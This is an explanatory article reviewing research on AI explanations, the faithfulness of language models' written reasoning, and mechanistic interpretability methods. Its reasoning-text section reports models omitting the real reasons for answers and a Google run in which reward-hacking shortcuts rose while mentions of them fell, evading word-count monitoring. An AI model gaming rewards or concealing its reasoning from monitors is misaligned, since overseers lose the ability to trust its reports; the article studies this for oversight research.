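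Captions raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 points and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their gains were about the same. An earlier group of 63 people, who read captions by the older GPT-4o, showed slightly larger gains.

Nobody tested whether the participants understood anything better. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. Most of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding, but this fits both real understanding and the illusion. The captions also did more than explain how to read the charts, because GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to present each chart as support for human decisions and to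 mention relevant improvements in accuracy. The caption for the circuit board, which ended with figures showing how much such charts had helped inspectors, produced the largest gain in perceived understanding of the seven, 0.53 points. A reader could trust the prediction more after seeing those figures without understanding the chart at all.

If the models were good and participants had trusted them too little, the added trust from the captions brought people closer to the truth. To test this, the researchers would have had to include some bad predictions and see whether trust in those rose too. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that trust ratings can't show whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

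### When explanations improve decisions

Explanations sometimes make people better at their jobs, and some of the best evidence concerns experts who look at images. Truss and colleagues describe experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps improved performance at finding manufacturing defects and at reading medical images. On a circuit board, the heatmap marks the area that most influenced the model's classification. According to the AI-written caption about circuit boards, inspectors caught 82.0% of defects without heatmaps and 93.0% with them, and worked just as fast. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective boards they rejected and the share of good boards they passed, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. These figures imply that the share of good boards they wrongly rejected fell from 4.8% to 0.4%, so they did not catch more defects simply by rejecting more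 boards.

A heatmap like this makes the model's verdict cheap to check. Checking is worthwhile when

cost of checking < chance of an error × cost of an error.

Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of boards and each mistake causes 30 minutes of extra work later. Skipping the check then adds an average of 1.5 minutes of work per board. If an inspector needs three minutes to search a whole board, it makes sense to accept the verdict unchecked, but checking makes sense if the heatmap lets them look at one connector for ten seconds. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance without making anyone more careful or more intelligent. The same comparison may explain why people in online experiments often don't check. With a flat fee, mistakes don't reduce their pay, so even a quick check isn't worth the effort.

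The apartment formula also made it easy for participants to check the arithmetic, such as that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1,050,000, but it gave them no evidence about what such an apartment would sell for. By contrast, an inspector who looks at the marked connector can see whether it is missing, and this evidence doesn't depend on the model being right.

The inspectors also knew what a good board looks like, so they could recognise a mistake once they were looking at the right place. Most research involves people without this kind of knowledge. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies since 2018 that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. By the reviewers' count, explanations and other attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

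Truss and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which explanations improved people's performance overall. The effect seems to vary with the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise. Such a result also depends heavily on what the explanations are compared with. The apartment model helped people a great deal compared with having no model, but seeing its formula added nothing. If a study compares people who have a prediction and an explanation with people who have neither, any gain may come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

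*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 paper about AI explanations by Bansal and colleagues, uses a stricter standard, under which a person and an AI working together should do better than either would alone. In the apartment experiments, people with the model did not meet this standard on ordinary apartments. They did better than people without it, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. To beat the model, they would have had to follow it on ordinary apartments and overrule it on odd ones, and seeing its formula did not help them do either.

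A good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Truss and colleagues cite Bansal's paper as part of the evidence that explanations can lower trust when they expose a model's weaknesses, such as reliance on a misleading correlation. The participants who judged the bar exam model needed this kind of explanation but received accuracy statistics. An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the advice is correct. In research that Truss and colleagues describe, people given such explanations picked up the faulty reasoning and kept using it after they had stopped working with the AI.

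The apartment experiments make it easy to imagine how even the circuit-board heatmap could mislead an inspector. If it marks a working connector while the fault is at the other end of the board, the inspector may check the connector, find nothing wrong and pass the board. A fair test of heatmaps has to include boards like this and count the faults that inspectors miss but would have found by searching the whole board.

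## Studies of the reasoning that language models write out

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside one of the company's language models while it added 36 and 59 and answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15, so you write 5 and carry the 1, and then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. But inside the network, one part had estimated roughly how large the sum was, another had computed that the last digit was 5, and the two results together gave 95.

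Both methods lead to 95, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. The model's account correctly shows that 36 + 59 = 95, and a reader can confirm the sum by checking the steps. But it doesn't faithfully describe how the model got the answer, so it could mislead someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes. A person who believes that the model carries the one might expect it to skip that step occasionally and answer 85. They would have no reason to expect 105, though a poor estimate of the sum's size could produce it as easily as 85.

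An explanation written after an answer can't have influenced it, but reasoning text comes before the answer and can. Researchers have therefore asked whether reasoning text changes the answer, whether it mentions what changed the answer, and whether readers can tell which parts of it mattered. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to the others. A shopping list, for example, strongly affects what someone buys, but it needn't mention why they want each item, and a stranger reading it can't tell which item was the reason for the trip.

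### Inserting reasons into a model's text

Changing the reasoning text is the most direct way to find out whether it affects an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 requests, one item, such as Albert Einstein, appeared in nearly every list. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, worded as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

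The sentence gave a reason for leaving the item out. Some reasons were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Each model answered each request 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each kind of reason, for 45,000 answers in all. The researchers also asked the models why they had left the item out and counted how often the replies gave the inserted reason.

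| Model | Item in list, nothing inserted | Item in list, extreme reason | Item in list, plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The insertions removed the expected item from most lists, which shows that reasoning text can change an answer. Ordinary reasoning text may have less influence, because an order to avoid Einstein is more explicit than most of what a model writes for itself. The lists also have no right answer, so nothing in the request strongly conflicted with the order.

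The models' explanations seldom included the inserted reason, especially when it was extreme. They usually gave a more respectable one, such as aiming for a range of scientific fields. However, the reported rates at which DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reason may be too low. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 altered answers. If they asked it every time, DeepSeek-R1 often had no omission to explain, because the item was still in its list. Excluding those cases could raise its rate for plausible reasons from 35.3% to as much as 63%, but its rate for extreme reasons would only reach 7%.

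Someone who read the reasoning text would have learned much more than someone who asked the model afterward, because the inserted sentence was visible in the reasoning but missing from the model's later explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence against trusting a model's reply to "Why did you do that?", but it isn't evidence against reading the reasoning.

Researchers use a different test to find out whether the reasoning text omits things. They put a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and check whether the model switches to B and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is one of the best-known of these studies. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises such tests as showing that models frequently base an answer on the hint without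 mentioning it in their reasoning. Someone reading that reasoning would see an argument for B but could not tell that the hint had led to it.

### When a model settles on an answer

Reasoning text can also make a decision appear to come later than it did. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared what nine open-weight models had written at each step with their internal states at that step. They converted the internal state into a probability for the correct answer and treated a probability above 30% as a sign that the model had settled on that answer. They also checked whether the written text had already given it.

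Suppose a model writes ten steps and states the answer in the tenth, but the internal probability of that answer rises above 30% at the fourth step and stays above it. The text and the internal state agree on the first three steps, when neither contains the answer, and on the last, when both do. They disagree on the other six, so the agreement is 40%. Across seven sets of problems, Li and colleagues found an average agreement of 61.9%. Agreement depended more on the type of problem than on the model. The lowest figure was 4.4%, for one model on planning problems, and one of the highest was 91.4%, for another model on logic problems.

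In 58% of the detected mismatches, the internal probability hardly changed while the model kept writing. Much of this writing seems to have contributed little, because when Li and colleagues replaced it with other text, the accuracy of the final answers fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This result makes it less likely that the models were using the extra steps to check their answers.

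The 58% figure is weaker evidence of early decisions than it looks. A probability can hold steady before a model has settled on an answer, and 85% of these steps did not show a stricter sign, that the internal state locks onto the answer at least two steps before the text gives it. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it would miss a model that settled early on a wrong one. The figure does show that the order of events in the text is a poor guide to their order in the network, at least for these models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters.

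### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can make reasoning text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. A typical example is a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results without solving the problem. A model can avoid such a penalty by solving the problem properly or by taking the shortcut without writing about it, and training reinforces whichever gets the better score.

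The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

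The first figure is misleading. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The silent ones would have increased from 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem was going away when it was getting worse.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning text, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning text was still worth reading.

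### Whether readers can tell which sentences mattered

Reasoning text that affects a model's answer is useful as an explanation only if readers can see how it affects the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can see this, using easy school maths problems and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. They chose a target sentence in the reasoning text, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted sentence. They repeated this for every earlier sentence except the one just before the target.

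Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions based on these results. Each question showed the reasoning up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had changed the target when the researchers deleted it. As a hint, participants also saw how the replacement sentence began. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Frequent users of AI did no better than other participants, and neither did people with a background in science or engineering. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants picked the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

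In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the reader has to pick the sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates all the numbers in the problem, and another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The correct answer is the "Hmm" sentence, though most people would probably choose the restatement.

After the researchers deleted the restatement, the model could still read the numbers in the question. Without the "Hmm" sentence, it started to write about what it should find first. It would very likely still have reached 540 metres, because the problems were easy and both models solved every one. The test therefore measures what influences the next sentence, and a reader who failed it might still have understood why the answer is 540.

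The average of 29% also combines two very different results. Participants scored 37.8% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on texts by Qwen-3. Guessing would have scored about 25% on both, so with Qwen-3 participants apparently had a consistent but wrong idea of what mattered, perhaps that sentences with numbers matter more than those without.

Deleting one sentence at a time can miss real influences. If two sentences both state that James runs three times a week, the model can use either one, so deleting only one does not change the target. The method then detects no influence from either sentence, even if deleting both would have changed the target.

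Levy and colleagues had the model always pick the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, to make sure that any change came from the deletion and not from chance. This creates a further difficulty, because the method can count a small influence and miss a large one. Suppose the model has a 51% chance of starting the target one way and a 49% chance of starting it another. A deletion that shifts these chances by only two points can produce a completely different sentence. Another deletion might reduce the chance of a sentence from 95% to 55% and leave the output the same.

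### Running the model many times from each step

Du and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the model pick tokens with its usual randomness and finishing the same reasoning many times. They measure the importance of a step with the formula

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same chance after it has also written a. A is Q(s, a) minus V(s), which reinforcement learning calls the step's advantage. Du and colleagues estimated these chances by running the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the original answer.

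In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look equally important, but the first did not change the chance that the model would reach its final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. With 50 runs from each place in the response, luck would almost never produce a gap that large, though it could easily produce one of ten percentage points.

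In maths solutions by the smallest model in the study, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text. The best model did better than chance, but it scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the random error in the estimates of each step's effect.

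The researchers then trained models for this task. Of the steps that these models ranked in their top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were important when the solution ended in a wrong answer, which is close to the ceiling, but only 8% to 16% were important when it ended in a right answer. Part of the difference may arise because a small model often goes wrong in the step where it states its final answer, and that step is easy to pick out. A step like the one that corrected the geometry solution would be much harder for judges to spot. AI judges seem to have some of the same trouble as Levy's participants, though nobody has given both groups the same test.

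The method also helps explain the tests with hints. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 stories about personal disputes and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that mattered. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of these responses, the hint had practically determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that mentioned the hint would not have changed it.

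A step with no advantage can still be necessary. If a model works out the same intermediate result every time, writing it down doesn't change the chance of the final answer, even if the model couldn't finish without it. Du and colleagues make this point, but one of their conclusions seems to overlook it. When they switched on a model's longer reasoning mode, the share of responses with a good chance of a correct answer from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But each of the 50 test runs included all the reasoning after the first step, so the result shows that the model reliably reaches the answer, not whether it could do so without writing anything.

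### Using reasoning text to judge an answer

Most users want to know whether to accept the answer and don't need to know which sentence changed the next one. The written reasoning can also be hard to read. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a flawed example to diagnose. Several found it too long and repetitive, and some had trouble following it where the model went back and corrected itself.

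In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reasoning text helps people catch wrong answers. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for every correct judgement.

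Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers. The other four also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The table gives two figures for the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The paper states one directly, and the other is calculated from the paper's figures for precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Since half of the answers were right, the calculated figure is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. For the group that saw only the answers, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%.

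| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong (stated) | Accepted when wrong (implied) | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 47% | 60.4% |

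In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning text accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and hardly any more of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments for and against. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning text is persuasive but not informative because it makes people accept more answers whether they are right or wrong. Nor do they support the claim that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

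The paper's introduction also states that reasoning text significantly increased false trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, false trust fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with reasoning text.

None of these differences is very secure. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so two groups could easily differ by up to 14 points through chance. The true margin is probably wider, because each person contributed four of the judgements. The seven-point difference between the answer alone and the arguments for and against is well within that margin, and reliably testing a difference that size would take about 200 people in each group. The 15-point rise for right answers is at the edge of what chance could produce. The study does support the conclusion that people with this background found the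 answers very hard to judge whatever they were shown, since even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another of its results is harder to attribute to chance. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the arguments for the answer, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning texts. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards, given only the problem and the answer, so they could not have contained any information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached the answer.

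### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

A common defence of reasoning text is that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it. Du and colleagues cite 2025 research by Emmons and colleagues in support. A model can add 36 and 59 internally and then describe any method. But for a long calculation or a complicated plan, it has to write down intermediate results to use later, and a reader can see them too.

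Du and colleagues' own results partly support this defence. On hard competition problems, responses almost always contained at least one step that changed the chance of the final answer. On GSM8K, a collection of easy school problems, fewer responses did. Levy and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, so their participants were looking for influential sentences in texts that the models may hardly have needed. Their test would be worth repeating with harder problems, but the participants would have to be able to follow the mathematics.

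Li and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. For five of their models, they measured how much accuracy improved when the model wrote out its reasoning. The improvement tended to be larger where the text and the internal state agreed less, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and problem set. One model got 98.3% of the planning problems right, but its text and internal state agreed on only 32.9% of steps. However, the correlation depends heavily on those planning problems, and a correlation using only rankings was not statistically significant.

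These findings are compatible, because a model can need the text it writes to reach an answer even if the text doesn't show when it reached that answer. For example, a model might have to list all the routes through a maze before it can choose one, choose the third as soon as the list is complete, and then write several more paragraphs comparing the routes. The list would be accurate and essential, but the comparison would look just as essential to a reader.

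The defence is also weakest for the influences that people most want to detect. A model can follow an expert's hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. The same is true of simple shortcuts, which may be why the model in Google's run could take more of them while writing about them less. A complicated scheme to deceive a user would be much harder to carry out without writing some of it down.

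These findings may not hold for the most advanced commercial models. Hao, Levy, Li, Du and their colleagues all used open-weight models, because their methods require the full reasoning text or access to the network itself. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead. A summary is easier to read, but it can lose more information. A summary of the geometry solution, which contained hundreds of steps, could leave out the sign error and still look complete.

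## Tests of methods that look inside neural networks

Researchers had to look inside a model's neural network to learn that it had not carried the one when it added 36 and 59. This kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out a network's computation from its internal states and connections. People have to interpret the readings these methods produce, just as they interpret an answer or a chart. It therefore helps to know what conclusions each reading supports and whether the method would produce a similar reading from a network that had learned nothing.

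### Reading an intermediate state as words

A language model will usually continue the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To produce that word, the model represents each token in the prompt as a list of numbers, which every layer revises. A token's list after a given layer is called an internal state, or activation. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing that token's own list of numbers with the final state of the prompt's last token. The token with the highest score is the most probable next token.

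With the logit lens, researchers take a state from a middle layer and score it against the vocabulary as if it came from the last layer. In an invented model that represents each state and each token with two numbers, a token's score is the state's first number times the token's first number, plus the state's second number times the token's second number.

| State at the last token | Paris (1, 2) | France (2, 1) | Rome (−1, 1) |
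|---|---|---|---|
| After a middle layer: (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| After the last layer: (1, 3) | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The middle state is closest to "France" and the final one to "Paris". Researchers can conclude that the middle layer contained information about France in a form that the output step can decode, but not that the model used it. As *PatchLens* explains, later layers can overwrite a word that ranks first in an earlier one, and a model may rely on information that never appears among the top words.

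Before building their tool, the PatchLens researchers held a workshop on the logit lens for thirteen philosophy graduate students. One student was looking for gender stereotypes and gave a model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions", and that caution was sensible. The result doesn't establish that the model produced a stereotype and then suppressed it, because stewards and pilots both work on planes and the word could have come up without any stereotype. The logit lens also doesn't show whether "steward" affected the answer.

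### Copying a state from one prompt into another

Activation patching changes a model's internal state instead of reading it, and it takes three runs. In the first, the model gets "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris", and the researchers save its internal states. In the second, it gets "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". In the third, the researchers repeat the Colosseum prompt but replace the model's state at one layer and one token with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run, and the remaining layers compute from there. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied state was enough to produce that answer in this prompt.

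How much this test reveals depends on which state is copied. Both prompts begin with "The", and a token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the states at "The" are identical and copying one over the other changes nothing. The next word depends only on the last token's final state, so copying that state always produces "Paris". The informative results come from states between these two extremes, so researchers repeat the test across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. If copying the state at "Tower" works in an early layer but not in a late one, the states of later tokens probably already contain the information by the late layer.

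The two methods produce different words in the demonstration that opens *PatchLens*. The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower" after layer 20. When a user copies that state into "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answers "Paris". The state probably holds more information about the Eiffel Tower than one word can express, and the Colosseum prompt calls for a city.

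A successful patch doesn't show exactly what the state represents. The state might hold only a location, or much of what the model has learned about the Eiffel Tower. One way to find out would be to copy it into "The Colosseum is made of" and see whether the answer changes from stone to iron. The patch also doesn't show that the model normally depends on this state, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

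### Checks with untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. The analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise produce about 50 positive results.

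Researchers can run a similar check in AI by applying a method to an untrained neural network, whose weights are random and so contain no learned mechanism. Adebayo and colleagues ran this check in 2018 on saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which pixels matter to an image classifier. Méloux and colleagues recount that such maps can still look plausible after the model's weights are randomised. A heatmap can trace the outline of a bird because the outline is in the photograph, whatever the network has learned.

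Méloux and colleagues collect similar results for methods that read internal states, such as the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's states. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights, and a probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. Even a network that has learned nothing turns "terrible" and "wonderful" into different numbers, and the probe can learn which numbers go with which kind of review.

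A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each state as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Researchers have also found apparently meaningful features in random networks with the same method. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter accepts this result but thinks the automatic labelling of features explains part of it, and notes that all three sample features from the random networks responded to a single token. A feature for the word "Tower" is easy to find in any network that receives the word as input, but a feature for landmarks in general would be much harder to explain in an untrained network.

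Methods that intervene on a network can also mislead. In causal abstraction, researchers write down a simple algorithm, look for parts of the network that correspond to its steps, and swap states to test the match. If they allow very flexible matches, they can find one even in a random network.

Suppose a probe recognises positive reviews with 78% accuracy in a trained network and 74% in an untrained one with random weights. Only the extra four points can count as evidence that the trained network learned about sentiment, because the probe reaches 74% even when the network has learned nothing. The trained network may well represent sentiment, but the 78% accuracy is weak evidence that it does.

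Méloux and colleagues propose testing every finding against stated alternatives, the simplest being a network with the same design and random weights. If training made no difference, a trained network would score higher than all of 20 such random networks about 4.8% of the time (1 in 21). When the researchers ran this type of test on probes, some findings disappeared and others became substantially weaker.

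Researchers can also shuffle the labels, which shows how well a probe can do when there is nothing to learn, or randomise only one block of layers, which helps to show whether a finding depends on what that block learned. Some of these checks need no more computation than a single run of the model. Researchers can use them and still do exploratory work, where a surprising reading is useful as an idea to test. But doing better than a random network is a low bar, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and a finding that clears it can still have several explanations.

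### Two circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a small network has two units, A and B, that both switch on when a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. The network answers "Paris" if at least one of them is on. Researchers want to find the circuit responsible, meaning the smallest set of parts that can produce the behaviour when everything else is off.

| Unit A | Unit B | Answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" |
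|---|---|---|
| On | On | Paris |
| Switched off | On | Paris |
| On | Switched off | Paris |
| Switched off | Switched off | Something else |

One team could report that the circuit is unit A, and another that it is unit B. Activation patching would support both reports, because copying either unit's state into the Colosseum prompt produces "Paris". The teams couldn't settle the disagreement by choosing the simpler explanation, since each circuit has one unit. A third team that switched off one unit at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither matters.

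This is a case of non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. The three lending models that fit the same records had a similar problem, but there the researchers could see only inputs and outputs. Here the researchers can see and change everything inside the network, and they still disagree because they chose different experiments. Someone who relied on the first team's report to remove the fact from the network would delete unit A, and the network would still answer "Paris".

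More experiments can settle this small case, because all four rows together show that the network follows the rule "A or B". But the number of combinations doubles with every added unit, so 20 units have more than a million. In large networks, researchers can try only a tiny share of the combinations, and other parts can compensate when one part stops working. Even exhaustive studies of toy models have found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

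Some researchers believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. Méloux and colleagues don't reject this view, but they point out that these researchers still need evidence that rules out the rival algorithms. When the evidence can't do this, they recommend reporting every explanation that fits. If a report on the invented network had named both A and B as possible circuits, the person who wanted to delete the fact would at least have been warned.

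### The dispute over readable neurons

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network to interpret. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single unit whose output is one number. Many researchers gave up on neurons because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can study the network, which is what sparse autoencoders are for.

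Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, helped to build this case but now rejects it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the evidence. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

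Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and came to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think it combined unrelated things.

Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most lenient measure.

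Better tools and newer models account for some of this change, but the 90% also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. He describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. A strict judge could call that several jobs. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough indication.

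Newsroom America reports that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. His team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly, as he and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Someone with these priorities would want to know what people can do with the neuron descriptions.

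Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A person may know 90% of the words in a contract without understanding what they have agreed to do. Suppose an answer depends on 50 neurons, and each neuron's description predicts its effect correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the explanation, the whole explanation is right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The figure may be higher in real networks, because several neurons often do similar work. Cammarata also concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

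### What would decide the dispute

Several recent studies support the view that neurons are a reasonable place to start. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. If that holds generally, training a sparse autoencoder helps researchers less than they had hoped.

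Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons respond and what they add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Because this neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has one simple effect on the output, two researchers could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it has a single function.

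Shone and Dunlap also found they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still interpret them. This makes Cammarata's position more plausible, but it also means that real facts resemble the example with units A and B, and describing one neuron gives only a small part of the explanation.

The most direct test of the claim comes from Goodfire itself. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, lists three results that would have counted against the claim. Neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire. The researchers tested the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and concluded that none of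 the three was the case, although some neurons do respond to a mix of unrelated things.

The model uses only some of its neurons for each token. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of those, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

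Random text is an easy comparison. If the judge is equally likely to err on passages that activate the neuron and passages that don't, and the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it correctly finds. A harder test would use closely related passages that don't make the neuron fire, such as texts about Utah for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also report two results without this weakness. Simulating a neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off, at least where it fires strongly. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

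The 2.9% figure comes from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated that part of the work on 23 open models. It measured what share of its neurons each model must keep if its error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token.

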